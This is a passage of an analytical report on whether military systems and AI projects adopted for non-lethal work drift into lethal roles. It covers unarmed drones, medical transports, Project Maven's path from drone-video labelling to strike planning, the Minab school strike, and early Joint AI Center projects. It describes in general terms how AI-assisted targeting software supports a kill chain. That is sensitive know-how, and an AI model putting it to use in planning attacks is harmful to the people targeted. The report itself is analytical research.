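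### Another weapon close at hand

The Global Hawk stayed unarmed even though it could carry the weight of missiles. Its larger version carries 3,000 pounds, more than six times the Predator's internal payload. The Air Force designed the Global Hawk to watch very large areas from about 60,000 feet, and it can stay up for more than a day and survey 40,000 square nautical miles in that time. Missiles would have left less weight for the sensors and fuel it needed to do this, and the Air Force already had bombers, fighters and Predators to attack what it found. These are probably the main reasons the Air Force didn't arm it, though no official explanation settles the question.

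The Navy's version, now called the Triton, is a clearer case. The roadmap stated that the aircraft "will be unarmed" before the Navy had chosen a manufacturer. The Navy planned it as a partner to the P-8, a new crewed patrol aircraft that carries torpedoes and anti-ship missiles. The drone could search the ocean and leave any attack to the P-8.

The letter M in a drone's designation is poor evidence that it is armed. The unarmed Triton is officially the MQ-4C, with the same M as the armed Predator, the MQ-1. The Fire Scout also had an M in 2007 Pentagon slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association.

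Britain's Watchkeeper surveillance drone also stayed unarmed, partly because Britain already had armed Reapers and Apache attack helicopters. The British Army ordered 54 Watchkeepers in 2005, first used them in Afghanistan in 2014 and announced their retirement in 2024. Payload limits didn't rule out weapons, since Israel had armed the Hermes 450, the drone the Watchkeeper was based on. But the Watchkeeper suffered years of delays and several crashes, which further weakened the case for arming it.

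The Watchkeeper, however, is a weak example of a harmless drone. The Army gave it to an artillery regiment, and its announced job included finding targets, so under the counting rules it had a lethal role from the start.

### Fear of escalation

The American U-2 spy plane has flown without weapons since 1955. Its early missions took it over the Soviet Union in peacetime, where an armed aircraft could have looked like the start of a nuclear attack. The United States stopped crewed reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory after a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

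Fear of escalation probably helped keep the U-2 unarmed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the plane still carried no weapons when it later flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was already dropping bombs. Its designers had saved weight wherever they could to get it above 70,000 feet. Bombs would have made it fly lower, and other aircraft could do the bombing better.

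Reconnaissance satellites stayed unarmed for a similar mixture of reasons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not guns or ordinary bombs. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other. Arming those satellites would have put that protection in doubt.

A reconnaissance satellite would also have been a poor weapon. A satellite in low orbit comes near a given place only about twice a day. If targets stay for an hour on average, as in the earlier calculation about missiles and drones, a weapon that came within reach every 12 hours could hit only about 8% of them before they left. The Soviet Union did put a cannon on Salyut 3, a crewed military reconnaissance station, apparently to defend it against other spacecraft. It fired the cannon in 1975 but never made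 armed stations routine.

### The armed Firebee

The Firebee jet drone began as a practice target for gunners and pilots, and the Air Force then adapted it for reconnaissance. According to *Air Force UAVs* (2010), Thomas Ehrhard's history for the Mitchell Institute, Air Force drones flew more than 3,500 combat sorties in the Vietnam War. They took photographs, acted as decoys, dropped leaflets and, in one case, drew a missile in order to transmit its radio signals before it destroyed the drone.

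Motherboard dates the weapons tests to 1971 to 1974. The Aviationist's *the dawn of the robot age* (2012) describes how they worked. An operator in a van flew the drone using a television camera in its nose, then switched the screen to the weapon's own camera to guide the weapon to the target. The early version couldn't fly with a heavy load on only one wing, so when it released a weapon it had to drop a dummy weight from the other wing. A later version fixed this and added a laser designator.

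So the Air Force had a working armed drone about thirty years before the Predator's first missile strike. Motherboard quotes Ehrhard as saying the service was "enthralled" with the idea of striking important targets by drone early in a war.

Cost was a serious obstacle. Ehrhard puts the cost of low-altitude drone flights in 1969 at $100 million for procurement and $250 million for operations and maintenance. A modified transport plane had to launch each drone, and a helicopter had to catch it in mid-air as it parachuted down. A mission directly involved almost 30 people, and the Air Force flew fewer than one a day.

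The drones' navigation also typically drifted by 3% of the distance flown, so a drone could be six miles off course after 200 miles. Before the 1973 ceasefire, the drones photographed less than half of their planned targets. These figures come from reconnaissance flights, but an armed Firebee would have needed much the same support and would have had to reach the right area before its camera could help. Fighter-bombers were available and could fly again the same day.

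The Air Force was also divided over who should control its drones. The bomber command operated them, and fighter commanders who wanted quicker support in Vietnam couldn't take them over. The fighter side formed its own drone unit to scatter strips of radar-confusing foil ahead of attacks. The unit went on alert in August 1968, but a bombing halt that November removed its mission, and it never scattered foil in combat.

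Big Safari, the office that later armed the Predator, already managed the Firebee contracts. So the Air Force had the engineers in the early 1970s, as well as a tested weapon, but it seems to have lacked a sponsor like General Jumper.

A programme without a sponsor may end before anyone can arm its system. Amber, the drone from which the Predator descended, stayed up for nearly 40 hours in a 1988 test, and its designer, Abraham Karem, had reportedly produced an armed version. Then Congress froze drone budgets, the Navy was not interested, and the programme ended without Amber entering service, armed or unarmed. Such cancellations provide little evidence about restraint, and the counting rules exclude them.

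### The strike drone that became a tanker

The Navy's MQ-25 Stingray began as a plan for a combat aircraft and became a refuelling drone, the reverse of the other cases. The Navy and DARPA started the work in 1999. The watchdog group POGO (2018) reports that their first aircraft was meant to mark targets for piloted planes. The Pentagon then made the Navy work with the Air Force on a drone that could attack deep inside enemy territory.

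That joint effort ended in 2006. The Pentagon told the Air Force to develop a new bomber and the Navy to develop a carrier drone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*. People in the Navy, the Pentagon and Congress kept disagreeing about what the carrier drone was for, and its requirements became less demanding.

In 2016 the Navy chose refuelling as the job for its planned carrier drone, now the MQ-25, because its F/A-18 fighters were spending flights refuelling one another and a tanker would free them for combat. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) says the goal is to deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. The developmental aircraft first flew in April 2026, and the Navy approved initial production in May. The Navy plans to buy 76 aircraft at about $256 million each, and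 the Pentagon expects the first to be ready for service in 2029.

The Navy made the change because it needed a tanker more urgently, not because it was reluctant to build an armed drone. The tanker, the MQ-25, will let the Navy's fighters attack more often, but by this report's definition it has no lethal role, and neither did the tanker that supported the Zarqawi strike.

The Stingray may not remain only a tanker. Janes reports that Representative Rob Wittman complained in a hearing that the tanker had displaced the long-range strike drone the Navy needed. Vice Admiral Kilby replied that the Navy was first learning to handle a drone on a carrier deck, and that the Stingray would later take on reconnaissance. Its observation period will begin when it enters service, and it will then be an open case like Spain's Reapers.

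### Hospital ships and medical helicopters

Medical transports gain legal protection by staying unarmed. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid attacks on hospital ships if a government has given the other side their names and descriptions at least ten days before using them. The ships must be white with dark red crosses (or another recognised emblem), help the wounded of any nationality and let the enemy search them.

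Medical aircraft have weaker protection. Under the First Geneva Convention, the enemy must not attack them while they fly at heights and times and on routes that both sides have agreed on. The 1977 Additional Protocol I, which the United States has signed but not ratified, extends the protection, but medical aircraft still need the enemy's agreement to fly over areas it controls.

A hospital ship or medical unit loses protection if its side uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy", though normally only after a warning. Medical staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Machine guns mounted on a helicopter go beyond this. A military may lawfully use a helicopter armed this way to collect casualties, but it should remove the red cross, and the enemy may then attack the helicopter like any other military helicopter.

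The rules also restrict surveillance. Using a hospital ship to spot targets would be a harmful act, and the Additional Protocol bans medical aircraft from carrying equipment to gather or transmit intelligence. Such restrictions are unusual, and a rule against weapons alone would still allow targeting support.

The value of the protection depends on whether the enemy respects it. In Afghanistan, US Army medical helicopters carried red crosses and no mounted guns, and often flew with armed escorts. Air Force rescue helicopters and British medical Chinooks flew without the emblem and carried machine guns. After an American soldier, Chazray Clark, died in September 2011, the writer Michael Yon blamed the death on a delay while the medical helicopter waited for an escort. Yon and several members of Congress wanted the Army to remove the crosses and add guns, arguing that the Taliban shot at the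 helicopters anyway.

The Army kept the crosses, replying that guns, ammunition and gunners would use weight and space that patients needed, and that armed helicopters would still need escorts in dangerous places. The critics were right that the emblem gave little protection against an enemy that ignored it. But their proposal would have helped only where a mounted gun made an escort unnecessary, and the Army also had to consider future enemies who might respect the cross.

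Export rules provide less incentive to leave drones unarmed. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that had 33 member countries in 2005, restricts sales of large, long-range drones whether or not they are armed, because a buyer could replace the cameras with a warhead. American officials did use their discretion to sell Italy an unarmed Predator in 2001, so whether a drone was armed could still affect a sale.

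### Unarmed drones that find targets

The strongest objection to the roster is that it counts only weapons, when unarmed systems also help to kill people. An unarmed satellite helped supply the coordinates for the second bomb dropped on Zarqawi. The commanders surveyed in 2004 ranked strike 12th for the large drones that serve a whole theatre of war, but ranked locating and marking targets second or third for every class of drone.

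The recount below uses the wider definition of a lethal role, which includes targeting support. It relies on the jobs and equipment that the Office of the Secretary of Defense described.

| Evidence of a lethal role | Types | Number and share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried weapons, or had a stated role or equipment for targeting or strike | Predator, Predator B, Hunter, Pioneer, Shadow, Fire Scout, I-Gnat-ER, Global Hawk, Dragon Eye, BATCAM | 10 (43%) |
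| Reconnaissance or guard duty that could supply targets | Raven, Pointer, Desert Hawk, ScanEagle, Silver Fox, Neptune, Tern, Mako | 8 (35%) |
| Mainly cargo, leaflets, weather or testing | SnowGoose, Onyx, Aerosonde, BUSTER, Maverick | 5 (22%) |

Three types carried weapons, but at least ten, and possibly as many as 18, had a lethal role. The Pioneer's first job was to correct the fire of battleship guns. BATCAM's full name, Battlefield Air Targeting Camera, suggests that it helped with targeting. The Global Hawk's lethal role is less obvious, but the roadmap lists its service in Iraq in 2003, along with the Predator's, as experience of strike missions.

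Six of the ten (Predator B, Pioneer, Shadow, Fire Scout, Dragon Eye and BATCAM) were meant for weapons or targeting from the beginning, so they did not drift. That leaves 17 types that could have drifted. The services armed two of them, or 12%. On the wider definition, four drifted, or 24%, because the Global Hawk supported strikes and the Army ordered I-Gnat-ERs with laser designators. If all eight doubtful types also supplied targets, the figure would be 12 of 17, or 71%.

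The range is wide because the answer depends on what soldiers did with the pictures, which an equipment catalogue can't show. The Pentagon was also trying to make the pictures easier to use for targeting. One of the roadmap's goals was to turn the position data attached to drone video into coordinates for guided weapons in under three minutes. Many of the causes that kept aircraft unarmed don't prevent this kind of change, because it adds no weight to the aircraft and the pictures are more useful for an attack when another weapon is nearby.

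## Was Project Maven ever a non-lethal programme?

Project Maven is the best-documented case of military AI moving from analysis into targeting, but its founders probably wanted it for targeting all along. The Pentagon presented it in 2017 as a way to sort drone video, and in 2026 software from the project helped American forces find and strike thousands of targets in Iran. Most of the evidence for the founders' intentions comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who did hundreds of interviews for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. In an excerpt from the book, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, she writes that the project's leaders "always intended to use AI for much more than surveillance".

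### The founding memo

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. It would supply computer vision, software that identifies objects in images, and build it into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Later it would bring similar technology to other intelligence work. Work didn't mention weapons or choosing targets, but he didn't rule them out. He asked for "actionable intelligence",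 which in a bombing campaign can include the location of targets.

When Project Maven launched, Breaking Defense (2017) reassured readers that it was "not SkyNet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Later that year Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, told a conference that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The Department of Defense reported his remarks in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He said the software would look for 38 classes of object, and he hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three. But in the same talk he spoke of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

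### Somalia and Google

Robert Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017, and the team met his deadline by sending algorithms to American special operators in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The software analysed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also labelled so many things that it distracted the analysts, and the operators disconnected it.

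An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military users and called the project's success "frankly incredible". The later account is more believable because it includes failures that Maven's own staff admitted.

Maven then sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the software. During a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. But more than half of the software's detections were still wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Cukor deliberately sent barely tested software into real wars, arguing that it would improve only through use. In 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan.

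Google supplied some of the algorithms. Cukor also wanted the company to build what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Google publicly described its work as flagging images for human review, for non-offensive uses only. It isn't clear how much Google's managers knew about Cukor's plans for the map.

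Within a year of the memo, details of Google's role had spread among its employees and then to the public (C4ISRNet, 2018). More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war". Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

### From labels on video to strikes

After Google's decision, Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir built the pilot for what became Maven Smart System, now the project's main product. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the system could directly support targeting, including in live-fire exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

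The corps took the system to Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By May it was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", which gave the time, elevation and slightly imprecise location of something they might attack. The Americans avoided the word "target" so as not to imply that they had joined the war. On some days they passed on 70 of these points using Maven, and 267 on the busiest day.

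American forces also used Maven for their own strikes. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped find targets for that month's air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract to give thousands of users at five of its major commands access to Maven (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

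The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System. On 9 March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record, a defence programme with its own continuing budget line. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes him as saying this would provide "stable funding".

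The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences again on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

### How the software supports a strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps that could follow.

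First, a computer-vision model detects the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. The system then puts the detection on a map with information from other sources, such as radar and intercepted signals. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. If a radar return and an intercepted radio call also come from that spot, the user has more reason to believe it is a launcher.

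Next, the user checks the detection and selects it as a possible target. A separate algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The user can compare how long each would take to strike, its distance from the target and its fuel. In Iran the system also generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Once a person approves the strike, the user can send the order through the same system and watch the result on a drone or satellite feed.

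Large language models (Anthropic's Claude for most of this period) let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. They speed up work related to a target but do not find objects in the video.

Maven Smart System therefore helps with every step of the kill chain, whereas the 2017 software helped mainly with the first, finding objects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. He described progress "from identifying a target to now coming up with a course of action".

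A commander still makes the final decision to strike, but people have a smaller part in the steps before it. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers had identified six points in the decision process where a human took part. By 2023 or 2024, computers were replacing people at three of those points and reducing the human role to supervision at one. Officials often promise a "human in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

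The protection provided by the remaining approvals depends on how carefully people check. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but a reviewer who accepts every conclusion won't catch its errors.

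### Did the purpose change?

One reading is that Maven drifted into targeting. Work's memo covered intelligence analysis, and the first algorithms could only label objects. The Army began testing the platform for targeting about three years later, after Google had left and another company had taken over the interface. The system proved effective in Ukraine, in a war nobody at the Pentagon had planned for in 2017. Jon Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon in those years and received a briefing from the Maven team, remembers that it often wasn't clear where to start with AI. Drone video was a practical place to begin.

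Manson thinks Cukor and his backers wanted to use AI to target people and objects "from the outset". Work told her that his interest in AI had always been about autonomy, including stationary systems that help make decisions. Manson sees Maven Smart System, which identifies targets and pairs them with weapons, as essentially that idea. The early team was also trying to put AI on drones and perhaps missiles. Manson told Hendrix that people said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting.

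Much of this evidence comes from interviews given years later, when Maven was famous as a targeting system and its founders may have wanted credit for planning it that way. Kraus also suggests that Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. But Manson's reading is the stronger one, because Cukor wanted the clickable dot while Google was still expected to build the map, before any of the later events that could have changed his mind. The founders also gain little from admitting that the public assurances were misleading.

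It applies more clearly to the people who led Maven than to the Pentagon as a whole. Cukor met years of resistance from other officials, and the armed services were slow to adopt his software. There is no public record of a single decision to approve Maven for targeting. Military leaders later spoke much more openly about what Maven was. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps early in the Ukraine war, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that it was a weapons system, and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

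The counting rules go by a programme's first public description, and even on that basis Maven is a marginal case. Its sponsors described it as video analysis, but the memo tied that analysis to a bombing campaign and never promised to keep it away from targeting. The Predator was marginal for a similar reason, and consistency requires counting both. Maven then counts as a drift into targeting support, with these dates:

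| Stage | Date | Time since first fielding |
|---|---|---|
| First fielding, in Somalia | Late 2017 | – |
| Capability: tests in direct support of targeting | 2020 | 2 to 3 years |
| Use: Ukraine strikes targets found with Maven | By mid-2022 | About 4½ years |
| Use: American air strikes in Iraq and Syria | February 2024 | About 6 years |

These are the latest likely dates. Maven's users in Afghanistan were already trying to identify and then target things, and there may have been earlier strikes that were kept secret.

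If Maven's purpose changed, the intervals measure how long an analysis programme stayed out of targeting. If its founders intended targeting from the start, the intervals measure how long it took to make the software work and persuade soldiers to use it. A researcher studying how often sincere sponsors change their minds should leave Maven out. This matters when there are few cases. If three of ten AI programmes had drifted, including Maven, removing it would lower the rate from 30% to 22%.

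### Scoring the Google letter

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees who signed the staff letter warned that once Google delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks.

They were right about Maven. Within about four years it was helping the Ukrainians find targets, and by 2026 its users could choose a weapon and order an attack through it.

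It is harder to judge whether the forecast came true for Google's own algorithms. They supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. No public evidence shows whether the algorithms helped locate anything that American forces attacked. The signatories also predicted lasting damage to Google's brand and its ability to recruit, but that prediction was never properly tested because Google left the project.

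The letter gave no date or probability, and "could easily" is a weaker claim than "will". The signatories deserve credit for getting the direction right when Google's managers were offering reassurance. But if Manson is right about the founders' intentions, they recognised an existing plan more than they predicted a change. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that outsiders can foresee drift in a programme whose sponsors are sincere.

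Google's exit probably slowed Maven but did not stop it. One member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone video. That is doubtful. The drone crew had followed the car for hours and misjudged who the driver was and what he was carrying, and software that correctly recognised the vehicle as a car would not have corrected those errors.

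### How much of the speed came from AI?

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000.

These are estimates of capacity. In Iran, Stanley said, Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That is about a fifteenth of the claimed capacity of 5,000 a day, so if that claim is right, something other than finding targets was limiting the attacks. It may have been the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time needed for approval, or a shortage of targets worth hitting. If software could propose 5,000 targets a day, but staff could check only 1,000 and aircraft could attack only 350, doubling the number of proposals would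 not increase the number of strikes.

The first day's total also doesn't show what AI contributed. Manson herself cautions that it "doesn't have to be because of AI". American planners had been collecting information on Iranian bases for years, and many fixed targets must have been on lists before the war began. To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar forces attacking similar targets with and without it, and nobody has published such a comparison.

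The better evidence is an assessment of the 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises, quoted by CSIS. It found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Comparing an exercise with a real war probably overstates Maven's effect. But even if the comparison is only roughly right, Maven greatly reduced the labour needed to produce targets. It also implies that the military could already work at that pace in 2003 if it assigned enough people.

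The head of Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. That is plausible for gathering data and comparing weapons, which used to take up most of an analyst's time. But the speed isn't evidence that anyone checked the targets well, and a count of targets struck presumably includes any hit by mistake.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the death toll at at least 175 and reported that the military had blamed the strike on a "targeting error". Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

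The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but walls and separate entrances had divided the two for years, and the school had a visible playground. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that some analysts had noticed the changes, but that the main targeting database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

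The military also had warnings that its information was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users to re-verify outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored the alerts for "expediency".

Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and old data. In September, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had also identified rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA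 director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true. Software that reads a wrong entry in a database can recommend a school as a target, and a person relying on the same entry can approve it. Nobody has established whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A slower process might have given someone time to compare new satellite images with old ones, but the database had been wrong for years, and people drawing up a list by hand might have included the same site.

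The Pentagon has not officially confirmed any role for Maven. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN's report on KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported on 15 October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October.

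### Logistics and budgeting

Maven is also spreading into work unrelated to choosing targets. Stanley said in September 2026 that it now supported logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He has also said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

The war with Iran gave the Pentagon a practical reason for this. Stanley asked whether the military's supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years. He said his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases". He wanted to connect supply data back to the factories so planners could prepare for a war lasting 90 or 180 days.

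Many of Maven's 100,000 users may therefore never see a target, just as most C-130 crews never flew a gunship. But supply officers and targeting officers use the same Maven platform, whereas cargo and gunship crews flew different aircraft. Improving Maven's map or search function for one group of officers will often improve it for the other.

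## What became of other AI brought into the military for non-lethal work?

Project Maven is well known because of what it became, so it can't show how often military AI takes on a lethal role. A fairer test is to follow projects that were listed before their outcomes were clear. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon created in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces, published a list of its first projects. There is no public evidence that any of them moved into targeting, although the centre was soon spending most of its project money on warfighting. By contrast, the American military reportedly used a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, during a deadly raid within two years of first gaining access to it.

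### The Joint AI Center's first projects

In May 2019 the centre's chief scientist, Jill Crisman, described four active projects. According to C4ISRNET, they covered predictive maintenance, disaster relief, cyber defence and office automation.

Predictive maintenance software looks for signs that a part is about to fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. The centre started by using it on military helicopters. The disaster project was meant to map wildfires in real time, because firefighters were planning with data at least 24 hours old. The cyber project was meant to detect intruders and stolen accounts on military networks, and the office project was meant to automate repetitive jobs such as searching for and entering data.

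Health was not among the four. It was probably added slightly later, since it appears in a list of the centre's work from July 2020 in FedScoop's *The vast majority of JAIC’s money is going toward warfighting* (2020).

| Project | Latest known state (July 2020) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter maintenance | Probably part of a "joint logistics" programme | Still non-lethal |
| Disaster relief | Continuing | Still non-lethal |
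| Cyber defence | Part of an information warfare programme that also did offensive work | Still non-lethal, with some doubt |
| Office automation | Probably part of a "business process transformation" programme | Still non-lethal |
| Health | Active | Still non-lethal |

None of the five is known to have ended or to have supported targeting by then, but this is weak evidence of restraint. Crisman's talk and the July 2020 list are only 14 months apart, so the four original projects were observed for a combined total of less than five years. If each had a 10% chance per year of drifting into targeting, there would still be about a 60% chance that none did in that time.

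The projects are hard to follow after 2020 because the centre did not plan to keep them. It had 30 by then, according to Tadjdeh, a reporter for *National Defense* magazine. Nand Mulchandani, the centre's chief technology officer, told her that its job was to get a prototype going and then hand it to a "customer" elsewhere in the military. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. If one of the early projects later took on a lethal role, it probably did so under a different owner and perhaps a different name.

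The cyber project is the most likely to have changed. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (March 2019) describes it as a way to save time for "cyber defense operators". By July 2020 cyber work belonged to the information warfare programme, and Mulchandani said the centre was working with US Cyber Command on some offensive projects. He called offensive tools "a huge goldmine of work". There is no evidence that the defensive software became part of those tools. Even if it did, breaking into a network would be a lethal role only if it helped someone aim a weapon.

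Maintenance and office software had less scope to become lethal. A model that predicts which gearbox will fail contains no information about where an enemy is. It does keep more helicopters ready to fight, but that is a non-lethal role, like the depot's work maintaining the F-16 used in the Zarqawi strike.

### New warfighting projects beside the old ones

In July 2020 Mulchandani, then acting director, announced that the centre was turning to warfighting. That year it was spending more on warfighting than on its five other programmes combined. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations* (2020) reports that the centre had awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year order worth up to $800 million to support this work, though Mulchandani did not expect to spend the full amount.

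Much of the work was for a planned network that would connect sensors to weapons across all the armed services. One project, with the Marine Corps and the Army, would sort the incoming messages of troops who coordinate artillery and air strikes. Mulchandani also described software that would pick out the important parts of large amounts of text to help people assess potential targets. He said humans would stay in full control of the centre's main new project.

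These were new projects with new funding. Nobody is known to have turned the wildfire maps or the maintenance models into targeting software. A count by project therefore shows no shift to lethal use, but a count by organisation would include a centre that went from helicopter maintenance to supporting strikes in about two years.

The centre itself would not count as a benign programme, however, because in its 2019 budget document it promised to "enhance readiness and lethality" and to build on Project Maven. Its leaders had started with useful projects that were easy to defend in public, but never claimed the centre would do only those.

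An engineer who joined in 2019 to map wildfires could still have been doing that in 2020. But the employer's main work had changed, and any shared software or data tools would also help the warfighting projects. The overlap later grew. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to move Maven itself into the centre's successor by 8 April 2026.

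### xBD and battle damage

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, helped to create another disaster project, called xBD. It is a public collection of satellite images for training software to recognise damaged buildings. Annotators outlined every building in a picture taken before a disaster, laid the outlines over a picture taken afterwards, and graded each building from 0 (no damage) to 3 (destroyed) (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, *xBD*, 2019). The collection covers 19 natural disasters and 850,736 buildings. Firefighting and emergency agencies helped to design the scale, and their experts checked a sample of the grades and found 2–3% wrong.

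The unit then held a competition for software trained on these images. The competition drew more than 2,000 entries, and responders used the best of them during California's 2020 wildfires, according to *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022).

As Knight's title suggests, software that recognises a collapsed house could also be useful after an air strike. The last step of the kill chain is assessing whether an attack worked, and analysts already do this by comparing pictures from before and after. Assessing damage does not by itself choose a target, but the software has helped to choose one if it marks a building as still standing and commanders bomb the building again as a result.

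Knight was answering a request to a Pentagon research service for work that could help automate battle damage assessment, and included xBD because some techniques from natural disasters might carry over. So by 2022, three years after xBD's release, someone in defence was interested in a military use for this kind of research, which is an earlier stage than deciding to use it. Knight documents only disaster work with xBD. One of the users was the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which also supports military targeting, but no public evidence connects its use of the competition software to strikes.

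Adapting a damage-detection model from disasters to wars would also take more than changing the images it analyzes. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) points out that a natural disaster usually hits a fairly small area once, while war damage can build up for months across a whole country. The paper describes an earlier model, trained on damage in Aleppo, whose accuracy fell by as much as 29% in other Syrian cities. If accuracy can fall that much between cities in the same war, a model trained on hurricanes and wildfires would probably need a lot of new data before a targeting team could rely on it.

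The 2024 paper cites xBD as the standard benchmark for disaster damage, but its method detects war damage using free radar images rather than xBD's images. Its tests cover 633,199 buildings in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. Its stated users are aid workers and the public. A search for papers on battle damage that cite xBD would find this one, but counting it as military use would be a mistake.

Operational military use of xBD is undocumented. But the dataset is free to download, so an army could train its own damage-assessment model on it without telling anyone, just as fighters could buy a consumer drone without telling the manufacturer.

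### How Claude reached military operations

A language model is far less specialised than a damage detector. The same model that summarises a maintenance manual for one officer can summarise intercepted messages for another, with no new hardware and often no new training. Because nobody has to convert it, it may take on a lethal role without anyone deciding to give it one.

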